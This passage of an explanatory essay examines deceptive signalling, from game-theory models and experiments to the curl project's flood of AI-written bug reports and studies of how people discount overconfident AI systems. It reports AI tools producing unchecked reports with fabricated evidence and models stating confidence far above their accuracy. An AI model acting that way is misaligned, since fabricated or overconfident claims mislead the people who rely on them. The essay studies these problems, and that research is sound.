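In Partners, senders falsely said "Invest" in about three-quarters of bad states, which roughly matches the running example with *d* at 0.74. The messages carried about 0.11 bits of information, compared with 0.56 bits in the chat treatment and 1 bit with full information. Receivers were mostly right not to invest fully, since "Invest" was true less than two-thirds of the time. Their most common response was partial investment, the choice they would make without any message.

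In the Partners treatment, where each sender kept the same receiver, senders told the truth in 40 per cent of bad states in the first round but in only 26 per cent over all rounds. Giving senders a new receiver each round made surprisingly little difference. Over the whole experiment, they lied in 79 per cent of bad states, compared with 68 per cent in Partners, and the gap could be due to chance. Wilson and Vespa were surprised to find so little honesty in a repeated game where honest communication is an equilibrium, because one-off cheap-talk experiments usually find more honesty than theory predicts.

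In Partners, senders who met a bad state in the first round earned on average 1.24 over the game if they reported it truthfully and 1.29 if they lied, a difference well within chance. Honesty brought no gain partly because 56 per cent of receivers invested nothing after "Don't", which left the truthful sender with nothing for that round.

A receiver can make honesty more profitable than lying by investing partially after honest bad news. Suppose that a sender sees a bad state, and that the receiver will respond to any lie by investing only partially from then on. Lying earns 1 now and 1/3 in each of three expected further rounds, a total of 2. If the receiver invests nothing after honest bad news, telling the truth earns nothing now and an average of 1/2 in each later round, a total of 1.5. If the receiver instead invests partially after honest bad news, telling the truth earns 1/3 now and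 an average of 2/3 in each later round, a total of 2.33. The receiver gives up some profit in bad states but still averages 5/6 per round, compared with 2/3 when it ignores messages.

Wilson and Vespa call this extra payment to the sender an information rent, and they attribute the lack of honesty in Partners to the pairs' failure to agree on how to share the gains from information. Pairs who could chat often solved the problem. In about three-quarters of the conversations, the pair mentioned the information-rent arrangement, though few mentioned a punishment for breaking it. Receivers then made a partial investment after 73 per cent of "Don't" messages, compared with 39 per cent in Partners. Pairs who discussed the arrangement were about 50 percentage points more likely to invest fully in every good state. However, pairs chose what to discuss, so the conversation may not explain the whole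 difference.

*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) gives another reason why receivers may have to leave senders a share. A threat to stop listening loses force if both sides would rather forgive a lie and start again. The paper proves that in repeated cheap-talk games with even a small conflict of interest, equilibria that survive this temptation always leave the receiver some distance short of the best outcome the game allows.

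## Whether signalling slides into babbling, and how it recovers

Every cheap-talk game with an equilibrium has a babbling one, but a signalling system won't necessarily reach it once senders start to deceive. Babbling requires receivers to ignore the messages and the messages to be unrelated to the state, and receivers can start ignoring messages long before the messages become uninformative. In the running example, the cautious receiver, who gains 1 by acting on a true "good" and loses 3 by acting on a false one, stops acting when *d* passes 1/3. The messages still carry some information as long as any honest sender remains. When nine in ten senders are deceivers, each message carries 0.05 bits on average, nearly all of it from the rare "bad". Complete babbling requires the honest senders to fall silent or start saying "good" too.

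### Who gives up first

Honest senders and deceivers both gain only when receivers act, so both have less reason to signal as receivers act less often. The outcome depends on which group stops first. Suppose, as before, that reporting good news lowers an honest sender's payoff by 0.3 and raises it by 1 if the receiver acts. Honest senders then report only while receivers act on at least 30 per cent of reports. If lying lowers a deceiver's payoff by 1 and raises it by 4 when the lie works, deceivers continue until receivers act on fewer than 25 per cent. Honest senders therefore stop first, which raises *d* and gives receivers even more reason to ignore the remaining reports.

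If each lie instead lowers the deceiver's payoff by 2, deceivers stop lying once receivers act on fewer than half the reports, while honest senders are still reporting. The remaining reports are reliable, and receivers who notice this should start acting on them again.

A deceiver who loses nothing by lying has no reason to stop. Such lying does most harm where receivers cannot tell senders apart, because honest senders then cannot keep receivers listening to them. Communication is hardest when every sender's interests are directly opposed to the receivers'. Senders would lose whatever receivers gained by listening, and they could avoid that loss by sending the same message in every state. No equilibrium therefore lets receivers benefit from cheap talk.

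### Why a small cost of lying can rule babbling out

When interests conflict only partly, even a tiny disincentive to lie can make babbling implausible. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2004) gives a sender two ways to communicate. One is a formal report, such as a sales forecast with supporting figures, which takes more work to falsify the further it strays from the truth. The other is a remark that takes no extra work to falsify, such as "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual."

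When senders lose almost nothing by falsifying, they all file the highest possible report, so the receiver can learn only from the free remarks. Kartik assumes that a receiver who sees a report lower than any that senders usually file will conclude that the state is the lowest possible. A sender in the lowest state who would rather be identified than grouped with the others will therefore file such a report, and the equilibrium breaks down.

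In the Crawford and Sobel example from earlier, the state lies between 0 and 1 and the sender wants an action 0.05 higher than the receiver does. In state 0 the sender's ideal action is 0.05. If the receiver identifies the state, she chooses 0, and the sender loses only 0.05² = 0.0025.

| Equilibrium | Action in state 0 | Sender's loss | Loss if identified | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
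| One message (babbling) | 0.50 | 0.2025 | 0.0025 | No |
| Two messages | 0.20 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | No |
| Three messages | 0.07 | 0.0003 | 0.0025 | Yes |

Only the most informative equilibrium survives. If the sender wanted an action 0.3 higher than the receiver does, babbling would be the only cheap-talk equilibrium. It would survive because the sender in state 0 would lose less under babbling (0.04) than if identified (0.09).

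The argument depends on how the receiver interprets a report that nobody was expected to file. If she took it for a mistake, the sender would gain nothing by filing it and babbling could persist. Kartik's result is also about which equilibria are reasonable, not how a population moves from one to another. It does not help against deceivers like those in the running example, who want the receiver to act whatever the state and so would never choose to reveal that they have bad news.

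### A signal with two audiences

Deception can also persist alongside belief because several listeners hear the same signal. *Why Animals Lie* (Rowell, Ellner and Reeve, 2006) models a signaller whose listeners have different payoffs, so a mixture of honesty and deception may attract mates while deterring competitors. Signallers and listeners both adjust their behaviour according to its current payoff, which can represent either learning or evolution. Deceptive signalling arises readily in the model, and listeners do not lose belief completely.

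The New York Times (2006) describes how the green frog's mating call survives occasional deception. A male's call attracts females, but also rival males that wait to intercept them. The caller usually courts whoever arrives but sometimes attacks, which drives off some rivals at the risk of hitting a potential mate. The call keeps working because females still do better by trusting it than by ignoring it.

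Some of the cases the researchers cite do not require two audiences. Small male green frogs sometimes lower their croaks to sound bigger, and male stomatopods, a kind of crustacean, raise their claws in threat even when they have just moulted and their shells are soft. Rowell explains that a rival will not gamble on the signaller bluffing. Babblers keep responding to drongos for the same reason, because missing a real danger is worse than reacting to a false alarm. This requires only one listener, so the mating call better illustrates the new idea about the role of a second audience. Reeve said at the time that the model still needed detailed experimental tests.

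### Cycles that never settle

A population may never reach babbling, even when senders and receivers have completely opposed interests. In *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012), the philosopher Elliott Wagner studied a game in which sending a message does not lower the sender's payoff, and the payoffs resemble those of rock-paper-scissors. Strategies spread according to how much better they do than the average. The population moves chaotically without settling at an equilibrium, and the messages still carry some information.

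A simpler game with two states shows how this can happen. Suppose senders gain when receivers guess the state wrongly, and receivers gain when they guess correctly. When most senders tell the truth, receivers who believe them do better, so believers spread. Liars then do better than honest senders and spread until receivers do better by taking every message to mean the opposite. Once most receivers do that, telling the truth is the best way to mislead them, and the cycle begins again.

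The messages are informative at nearly every point in the cycle. A message carries 0.19 bits when three-quarters of senders tell the truth, and the same when three-quarters lie. But receivers are always responding to what senders were doing earlier, so over a full cycle they guess correctly half the time, as they would under babbling. If even a few individuals switched strategy at random, the cycle would shrink towards the babbling point at its centre.

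Experiments with artificial agents suggest that communication depends on how much the agents' interests conflict. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao and colleagues trained neural networks to negotiate over a set of items. Self-interested agents failed to make effective use of a channel of free, initially meaningless symbols, while agents rewarded for their joint result learned to use it. In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Noukhovitch and colleagues found that agents with partly conflicting interests could learn to communicate, and did so more when their interests were more closely aligned. The agents in these experiments had to invent a code, so those that failed to communicate may never have learned how, rather than having stopped because of deception.

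### Doublespeak

Deception can also leave receivers partly informed indefinitely. In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) consider a sender who receives an endless series of noisy readings about a fixed state, sends a message after each, and can lie without penalty. Receivers know how accurate the readings are but not whether the sender is honest, and they do not see the truth before they act.

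Suppose each reading is right 75 per cent of the time. If the state is good, an honest sender will say "good" in about 75 per cent of messages. A deceiver who always wants receivers to believe in a good state can ignore the readings and say "good" at random 75 per cent of the time. However many messages arrive, the receiver cannot distinguish an honest sender in a good state from this deceiver in either state. If a fifth of senders are such deceivers and the two states are equally likely, the probability of a good state settles at 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83. A single "good" conveys the same probability in the running example when *d* is 0.2. The endless stream adds nothing because the deceiver has matched its whole pattern.

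A greedy deceiver who said "good" 90 per cent of the time would give itself away, because no honest sender could produce that pattern, and receivers would learn to ignore its messages. Cheng and Hsiaw use "doublespeak" for misinformation that an honest sender could plausibly have produced. They show that receivers can see through other misinformation in the long run, unless the messages are pure noise.

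A malevolent sender, who wants receivers to be wrong, can instead reverse every reading. A stream in which 75 per cent of messages are "good" then means either an honest sender and a good state or a malevolent sender and a bad one. Suppose two people both think good and bad states equally likely, but one thinks the sender has an 80 per cent chance of being honest and the other thinks 30 per cent. After the same endless stream, the first puts the probability of a good state at 80 per cent and the second at 30 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from different initial beliefs about the sender, so more messages will not bring their estimates closer.

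Receivers usually learn more from doublespeak than from babbling, but if the sender is likely enough to be deceptive, they can do worse than if they had ignored every message. In the model, letting receivers pay to check the facts does not make senders more truthful, because too few receivers check. Concern for reputation can make more kinds of sender tell the truth. But for some senders it is strong enough to discourage doublespeak and too weak to sustain honesty, so neither an informative nor a doublespeak equilibrium exists.

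### Babbling as a punishment

In a repeated game, the prospect of babbling can keep a sender honest. Suppose one sender faces the cautious receiver repeatedly and gains 1 whenever she acts. She never acts without information, so babbling would leave him with nothing. While she believes him, honest reports lead her to act in half the rounds. If there are three more rounds on average, lying once in a bad state gains him 1 now but loses him 1.5 later, so he does better to tell the truth.

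The threat weakens if the receiver would rather forgive a lie. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* illustrates this with the parent of a child who sometimes lies. In the example, a sender who expected to be forgiven more than a third of the time would lose less than 1 by lying, so he would lie.

A punishment can survive renegotiation if it doesn't waste the sender's information. In the paper's simplest game, with two states and two actions, the sender keeps telling the truth after a lie. The receiver sometimes uses the information to choose the action that is best for her, and sometimes chooses the one that is worst for the sender. The main results assume that each player can observe the other's strategy after every round, though they largely hold if the players see only the state, message and action.

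Babbling is no punishment for a sender who prefers it. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012), in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, give an example in which two states, left and right, are equally likely, and the sender always wants the receiver to go right. With one of the payoff values they allow, the game looks like this:

| State | Receiver goes | Sender gets | Receiver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1.5 | 1 |
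| Left | Right | 2 | 0 |
| Right | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |

If the sender and receiver play once, the sender always claims "right", so the receiver ignores him and goes right. The sender gets 2 and the receiver averages 1. If the sender told the truth and the receiver followed, the sender would average 1.75 and the receiver 1.5. The sender would rather babble, so the receiver needs another way to keep him honest.

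In Renault and colleagues' arrangement, the receiver follows at most 50 claims of "right" and 50 of "left" in every block of 100 messages. Once she has followed 50 of either, she takes the other action until the block ends. She therefore goes left half the time whatever the sender says. Because this lowers his payoff by 0.5 in a left state but by 1 in a right one, his best plan is to say "left" when it is true. The receiver keeps to the arrangement because the sender would otherwise start babbling, and her payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1.

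The receiver can apply this quota without seeing the true state. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, shows that quotas can work even when the sender never learns what the receiver did, as with a doctor who cannot tell whether a patient took the medicine. The receiver must know how often each state occurs and deal with the same sender for a long time. Jain's definition of equilibrium also lets players ignore very small gains. Jain notes that earlier work with a stricter definition found that repetition could not close the gap between what a sender achieves with cheap talk and what she could achieve by committing to a rule.

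### The curl bug bounty

In the software project curl, unreliable signals became common, the receivers changed the rules, and reliability returned. curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has up to 30 billion installations. From April 2019 the project offered rewards for reports of security vulnerabilities submitted through the platform HackerOne. The rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026).

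The programme worked well at first, but in 2025 the project received many reports that AI tools had written and nobody had checked, which Stenberg calls "AI slop". In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he put them at about a fifth of that year's submissions. He also noticed poorer reports that were not obviously AI-written. The rates below come from his blog.

| Period | Reports confirmed as vulnerabilities | Volume of reports |
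|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | More than 15% | Less than half the 2025 rate |
| 2025 | Under 5% | About two a week by July |
| March and April 2026 | 15–16% | About double the 2025 rate |

Some reporters fabricated evidence. In May 2025, one described an attack through a curl function that did not exist and included a fake debugger session. Others seemed to believe they were helping, and senders earned nothing from false reports that the team rejected. Many reports were therefore unreliable without being deceptive in the functional sense, but the team still had to investigate them.

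Three or four of the security team's seven members read each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it, so a report took at least an hour and a half of work. At that minimum, finding one vulnerability took about ten hours of reading when 15 per cent of reports were genuine, and 30 hours when 5 per cent were. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

The team nevertheless kept reading the reports. A missed flaw in such widely used software could do far more harm than a wasted afternoon, so the team could tolerate many false reports for each true one. The reports also remained useful, as the programme's count of confirmed vulnerabilities rose from 81 in July 2025 to 87 by late January 2026.

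#### Remedies that failed

HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report as not applicable. The penalty meant little to newcomers, and bans failed, because people could open another account the following week. Stenberg also added a question asking reporters whether they had used AI. By Brockmeier's account, the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

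In his weekly letter of 20 December 2025, Stenberg counted twelve HackerOne submissions in a week, none of them confirmed. He also mentioned a stream of good reports, some by email. His letter of 16 January 2026 described seven submissions within sixteen hours, some of which identified real bugs, but none of which identified a vulnerability.

The project announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the rewards would end on 31 January. Anyone could still report a vulnerability privately, through the code-hosting site GitHub or by email, but would not be paid. People could also still propose changes to the code, known as pull requests. Around 200 automated checks run on each one, so the developers need not spend time on a change until it passes.

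Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Since those projects also paid, money alone cannot explain the difference, and Stenberg left its cause open. He expected the best reporters to continue without a reward. As in the earlier example, the project was trying to make the deceivers give up first, here by removing a reward that mattered more to them than to the best reporters.

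#### What happened after the closure

Early results were discouraging, and on 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. The project also found GitHub's reporting system inadequate and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026).

By 22 April, when Stenberg published *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with some help from AI, but the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to its old level. More of the rest described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities.

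This recovery is hard to attribute to the closure, because the rewards ended, the reporting platform changed twice and AI tools improved, all within a few months. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. The end of curl's bounty cannot have caused the change in those projects, so better tools are more likely to be the main cause. If so, many unreliable senders may have become reliable without anyone identifying or excluding them.

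Success created another problem, the volume of reports. When Stenberg wrote his letter of 5 June 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day and had thirteen vulnerabilities awaiting announcement, more than for any previous release. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. From 26 October it required people to submit less serious vulnerabilities publicly so that others could help assess them (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026).

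In November an AI scanning service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) records that the team accepted five, or 11 per cent. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one proposed a fix that would have introduced the flaw it described. The team had raised its threshold for a minor vulnerability, so the 11 per cent is not directly comparable with earlier rates. By then the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

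curl never reached babbling, even when only one report in twenty was genuine. The signal became too expensive to read before it became meaningless.

### How a signal recovers

Receivers can restore an honest sender's credibility by keeping a separate record for each sender, but only if a new identity is hard to obtain. Suppose 150 people open accounts in a month, 100 of them deceivers returning after a ban and 50 of them honest newcomers. Two-thirds of the new accounts belong to deceivers, so a cautious receiver should ignore every new account. Separate records then restore the credibility of established senders but not of honest newcomers. Good evidence that does not depend on identity, such as a working demonstration, would help newcomers more.

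Verification can make even an unreliable signal useful. If *d* is 1/2, the cautious receiver loses on average by acting on "good". Suppose she can check the true state first, which reduces her payoff by *c*. Two in three "good" messages are true, and she gains 1 from each of those and avoids acting on the false ones, so her average gain is 2/3 − *c* per "good" message. Checking is worthwhile whenever *c* is below 2/3. The curl team handled reports in a similar way, which explains why the time needed for each one mattered so much.

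The sender can sometimes do most of the work of checking a claim. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg asks reporters to include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. Anyone can write a plausible description of a flaw, but the security team can run a reproducer to see whether it works. The reproducer is effectively a new signal that is harder to fake than a written description. A new signal may also lose its value, as tailored cover letters did.

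A charge for false signals can deter deceivers while costing honest senders little. Suppose a reporter pays a $10 deposit and gets it back if the team confirms the report. A careful reporter who is right nine times in ten loses an average of $1 per report, while a careless one who is right one time in twenty loses $9.50. Stenberg considered charging a fee for reports to curl but rejected it because international payments and disputes would have created more work, and the charge might have discouraged some people with genuine findings. Dropping the reward instead reduced what both careless and honest reporters could earn.

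### The feedback trap

Recovery also depends on whether receivers find out that the signal has improved. Suppose that *d* is 1/2, so the cautious receiver ignores "good", and that she learns whether a message was true only by acting on it. If *d* then falls to 0.1, acting on "good" would earn her 0.64 on average, but she sees no change and still believes that it would lose her 0.33. Honest senders cannot correct her by being accurate, because she never acts on their messages, and deceivers have no reason to reform to win her back.

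She can escape by occasionally acting on a message she distrusts. Ten such trials would lose her 3.3 on average if the senders had not changed, and earn her 6.4 if they had. But ten trials may not settle the question, because improved senders would make roughly two false reports in ten, and unchanged senders would make two or fewer about 30 per cent of the time. A longer test can be worthwhile for a receiver who expects hundreds more messages. A receiver who expects only one cannot benefit from testing, even though later receivers might. One-off buyers in a market can therefore go on distrusting sellers who have become honest.

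Public records can help credibility recover if they do not depend on people acting on the signals. In the trust model from *Dynamic Persuasion*, a seller's score rises whenever she admits that a product is poor and falls whenever someone detects a lie, so an honest seller can rebuild her score even if nobody is buying. But the score counts only detected lies, so it overstates the honesty of dishonest sellers. If a seller lies about half her poor products and buyers detect a fifth of the lies, her score settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.83, although her true honesty rate is 0.5. The model also assumes that lies can be detected without a sale. Where detection relies on returns and customer reviews, a seller whom nobody trusts would have little record.

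curl avoided the trap because its team investigated reports even when it expected most of them to be false. That is how it discovered the improvement in the spring of 2026. When it closed the reporting channel in July, it lost this source of evidence, but Stenberg also belonged to the security teams of other projects. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he noted that the flow of reports there had not really slowed.

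A sender can also offer to cover the receiver's losses from testing his messages. If the sender in the example promised to repay the cautious receiver's loss of 3 whenever "good" turned out to be false, the receiver could act on the message without risk and learn whether it was true. An honest sender would never have to pay, but a deceiver who always said "good" would pay 1.5 per message on average, more than the 1 he gains when she acts. The guarantee works only if the truth becomes known and the receiver can make the sender pay.

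## Whether people learn to discount confident claims from AI

Suppose half of an AI assistant's claims are 90 per cent likely to be right and the other half 60 per cent. A user who acts on a claim without checking it gains 1 if it is right and loses 4 if it is wrong. Like the cautious receiver, she faces a threshold, and should act without checking only on claims that are more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

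If the assistant labels each claim with its true probability, she acts only on the 90 per cent claims. Each earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average, and since they make up half of all claims, she gains 0.25 per claim. If every claim sounds certain, the claims are just as accurate, but she cannot tell the two groups apart. Three claims in four are right, which is below her threshold, so she should act on none of them and gains nothing.

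The table adds an assistant whose confidence is too high but still differs between the two groups.

| Labels on the 90% and 60% claims | Gain per claim if she trusts the labels | Gain per claim once she has learned what they mean |
|---|---|---|
| "90%" and "60%" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "99%" and "85%" | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| "99%" and "99%" | −0.25 | 0 |

A receiver can undo the distortion in the second row, just as she can correct for referees who all inflate their grades by a point, but she can't undo the one in the third. What a user can learn therefore depends less on whether an AI system is overconfident than on whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

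### Learning to read an overconfident system

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can undo this kind of distortion. They gave 200 people recruited online 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10 per cent. They judged whether the answer was correct and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the scores meant.

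Li and Steyvers assigned each participant to one of four versions of a simulated AI. All four were right half the time and differed only in how their confidence related to their accuracy.

| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
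| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants who used the overconfident version at first accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials they accepted 19 per cent of the wrong answers and 92 per cent of the right ones. They had learned to discount its claims selectively, and they ended up as accurate as people who had used the standard version.

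### How the discounting develops

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two quantities for each person. Baseline trust, *b*, is how far the person trusts the AI regardless of its score. Sensitivity, *w*, is how much a higher score raises that trust. If *c* is the stated confidence and *v* is the probability that the person gives to the answer being right, then

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)),

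using natural logarithms. Participants began with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. They therefore took a stated 50 per cent to mean about 65 per cent and a stated 90 per cent to mean about 89 per cent.

After each trial, the prediction error is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus *v*. Baseline trust changes by this error times a learning rate, and sensitivity changes by the error times its own learning rate times log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)). Each learning rate can differ between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

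Suppose an answer given with 90 per cent confidence turns out to be wrong on the first trial. The prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. In the overconfident version, the estimated learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, so baseline trust falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.59. The person now takes "90 per cent" to mean 82 per cent and "50 per cent" to mean 55 per cent.

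Over 50 trials, average baseline trust in this version fell to −1.9, while sensitivity rose to about 2.8. With those values, a person takes a stated 50 per cent to mean 13 per cent and a stated 90 per cent to mean 99 per cent, so participants had become more sceptical of middling scores and more trusting of high ones. The model correctly predicted 75 per cent of participants' individual judgements.

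### When confidence runs backwards

In the reversed version, low confidence meant that the AI was probably right. The scores were as informative as in the standard version, and participants only had to read them the other way round. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if they were right on no more than 60 per cent of the last 20 trials. By that measure, 44 per cent of participants in this version did not learn, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the other versions.

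Participants who learned ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so they trusted the AI less when its confidence score was higher. Non-learners ended at 0.01 and almost ignored the score, even though it was informative. Both groups had started by believing that higher confidence meant higher accuracy, and the non-learners seem to have given up that belief without adopting the opposite one. When the AI was wrong, learners adjusted their sensitivity at a rate of 0.50 and non-learners at 0.015.

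Real assistants are unlikely to behave this way, but the other three versions were also easier than most real use. Participants saw confidence as a number, whereas a chatbot often conveys it only through its tone. They learned the truth immediately, even about answers they had rejected, so nobody could fall into the feedback trap. The confidence scores for right and wrong answers were far enough apart that an ideal observer could have judged 97 per cent of the answers correctly. Li and Steyvers note that the experiment lasted a single session and that participants could not make independent judgements about the task.

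### How well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Some recent models come close to sounding certain about every claim. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on question-answering tasks and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost every answer 90 or higher. Its average rating was about 98, but only about 82 per cent of its answers were right. In one set of 123 answers, only five were rated below 90, and four of those were wrong. Low ratings were therefore useful warnings, but too rare to catch most of the errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. It was close to calibrated on one version of the test and mildly overconfident on the other.

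A confidence of 98 per cent would justify acting on a claim as long as the loss from a false one was less than 49 times the gain from a true one. With an accuracy of 82 per cent, the limit is about 4.6 times. The user in the opening example, who loses 4 on a false claim, would still gain about 0.1 per claim on average by acting on every claim. A user who lost 10 would lose about 1 per claim on average if she believed the scores.

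In other tests, stated confidence is badly inflated but still helps to rank claims. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each and then attempted them. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because they had already been solved or were badly formulated, and compared the probabilities with the results for the rest.

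| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved 9 of the 87 problems, though the probabilities it gave implied about 54. A mathematician who took those probabilities literally would have wasted a lot of effort. But the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 per cent chance, and only 5 of the other 70, so someone who could attempt only a few would have done well to start with those it rated highest. Nine successes are too few to show precisely how well its ratings ranked the problems. The model also chose the problems because it rated its chances highly, which tends to select those where its estimates were too high.

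Calibration varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The gap was about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller but newer model. A human tester had the smallest gap. A user who has learned how far to trust one model may have to learn this again for another.

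The wording of the request also affects how confident a model sounds. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that assess whether text is faithful to its source. A revised prompt reduced every model's calibration error and spread their scores more widely. Some of the uniform certainty that users see may therefore come from how they or the software ask for confidence, which is easier to change than the model.

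### Advisers with a track record

Most people who use a chatbot get an argument rather than a score. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to such arguments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer.

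To give the model a track record, the researchers had it argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some groups learned the right answer after each conversation, and the others never did.

| Experiment | Participant's confidence in the final question | Feedback | Switched after an always-right record | After a half-right record | After an always-wrong record |
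|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (conversations only) | High | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (conversations only) | High | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 (language model only) | High | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

Participants who received feedback discounted a model that had been wrong. Those who received none followed the model about equally often whatever its record. In Experiment 3 their rates were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. That experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive it or not.

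In Experiment 3, the final question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. When the AI had a perfect record, 67 per cent of participants followed it and so gave up a correct answer. They had good reason to trust it, much as receivers in Sobel's model trust an enemy who has told the truth until the stakes are high enough for a lie.

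Experiment 3 also included groups who saw a one-line recommendation from the model instead of having a conversation with it. With feedback, 25 per cent followed the recommendation after an always-right record and 6 per cent after an always-wrong one. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. Conversation made the model more persuasive, but people learned from its record even when it gave no reasons. They may simply have learned how often its recommendations were right, as one would with a weather forecast.

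Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. GPT-5's success rate was 55 per cent when it had been right half the time and 90 per cent when it had a perfect record. The human advisers' rate rose only from 45 to 51 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see an AI's past behaviour as a better guide to its future behaviour than a person's. Alternatively, the human advisers may have explained even right answers badly. Participants also trusted GPT-5 more from the start. In the first conversation, before it had any record, GPT-5 persuaded 83 per cent of participants who disagreed with it, compared with 50 per cent for the human advisers.

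### Why discounting fails without feedback

Part of the explanation is what participants could observe. In the first four conversations of Experiments 1 to 3, the questions included two that the participant had answered correctly and two they had answered wrongly, all with high confidence. An assistant that was always right agreed with the two correct answers and disputed the two wrong ones, while one that was always wrong did the opposite. Either way, the participant saw two agreements and two disagreements.

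If the participant is 90 per cent sure of each answer, each disagreement multiplies the odds that the assistant is the always-wrong kind by nine, and each agreement divides them by nine. Two disagreements and two agreements therefore cancel out exactly. Without feedback, even a perfect reasoner could not have told the two assistants apart by counting agreements. The only other evidence was the quality of the arguments.

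The arguments helped participants somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3 without feedback, when the assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent if it was wrong. But those who had resisted false answers did not become warier of the assistant by the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. That caution would have been reasonable, since 45 per cent of the answers they gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

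People may do better where their confident beliefs are more often right, because an assistant that repeatedly contradicted things they knew would stand out. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people learned without feedback how good human or numerical advice was, partly by comparing it with what they already knew. Their own design removed much of that information by balancing agreements and disagreements, so it shows only that discounting can fail without feedback. Participants were also mostly students, earned nothing extra for being right, and had only five short conversations.

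Real users often lack feedback for other reasons. They tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes errors hard for them to notice. Someone who follows career or dietary advice may wait months for a result, and a job application could be rejected for many reasons besides the assistant's advice.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

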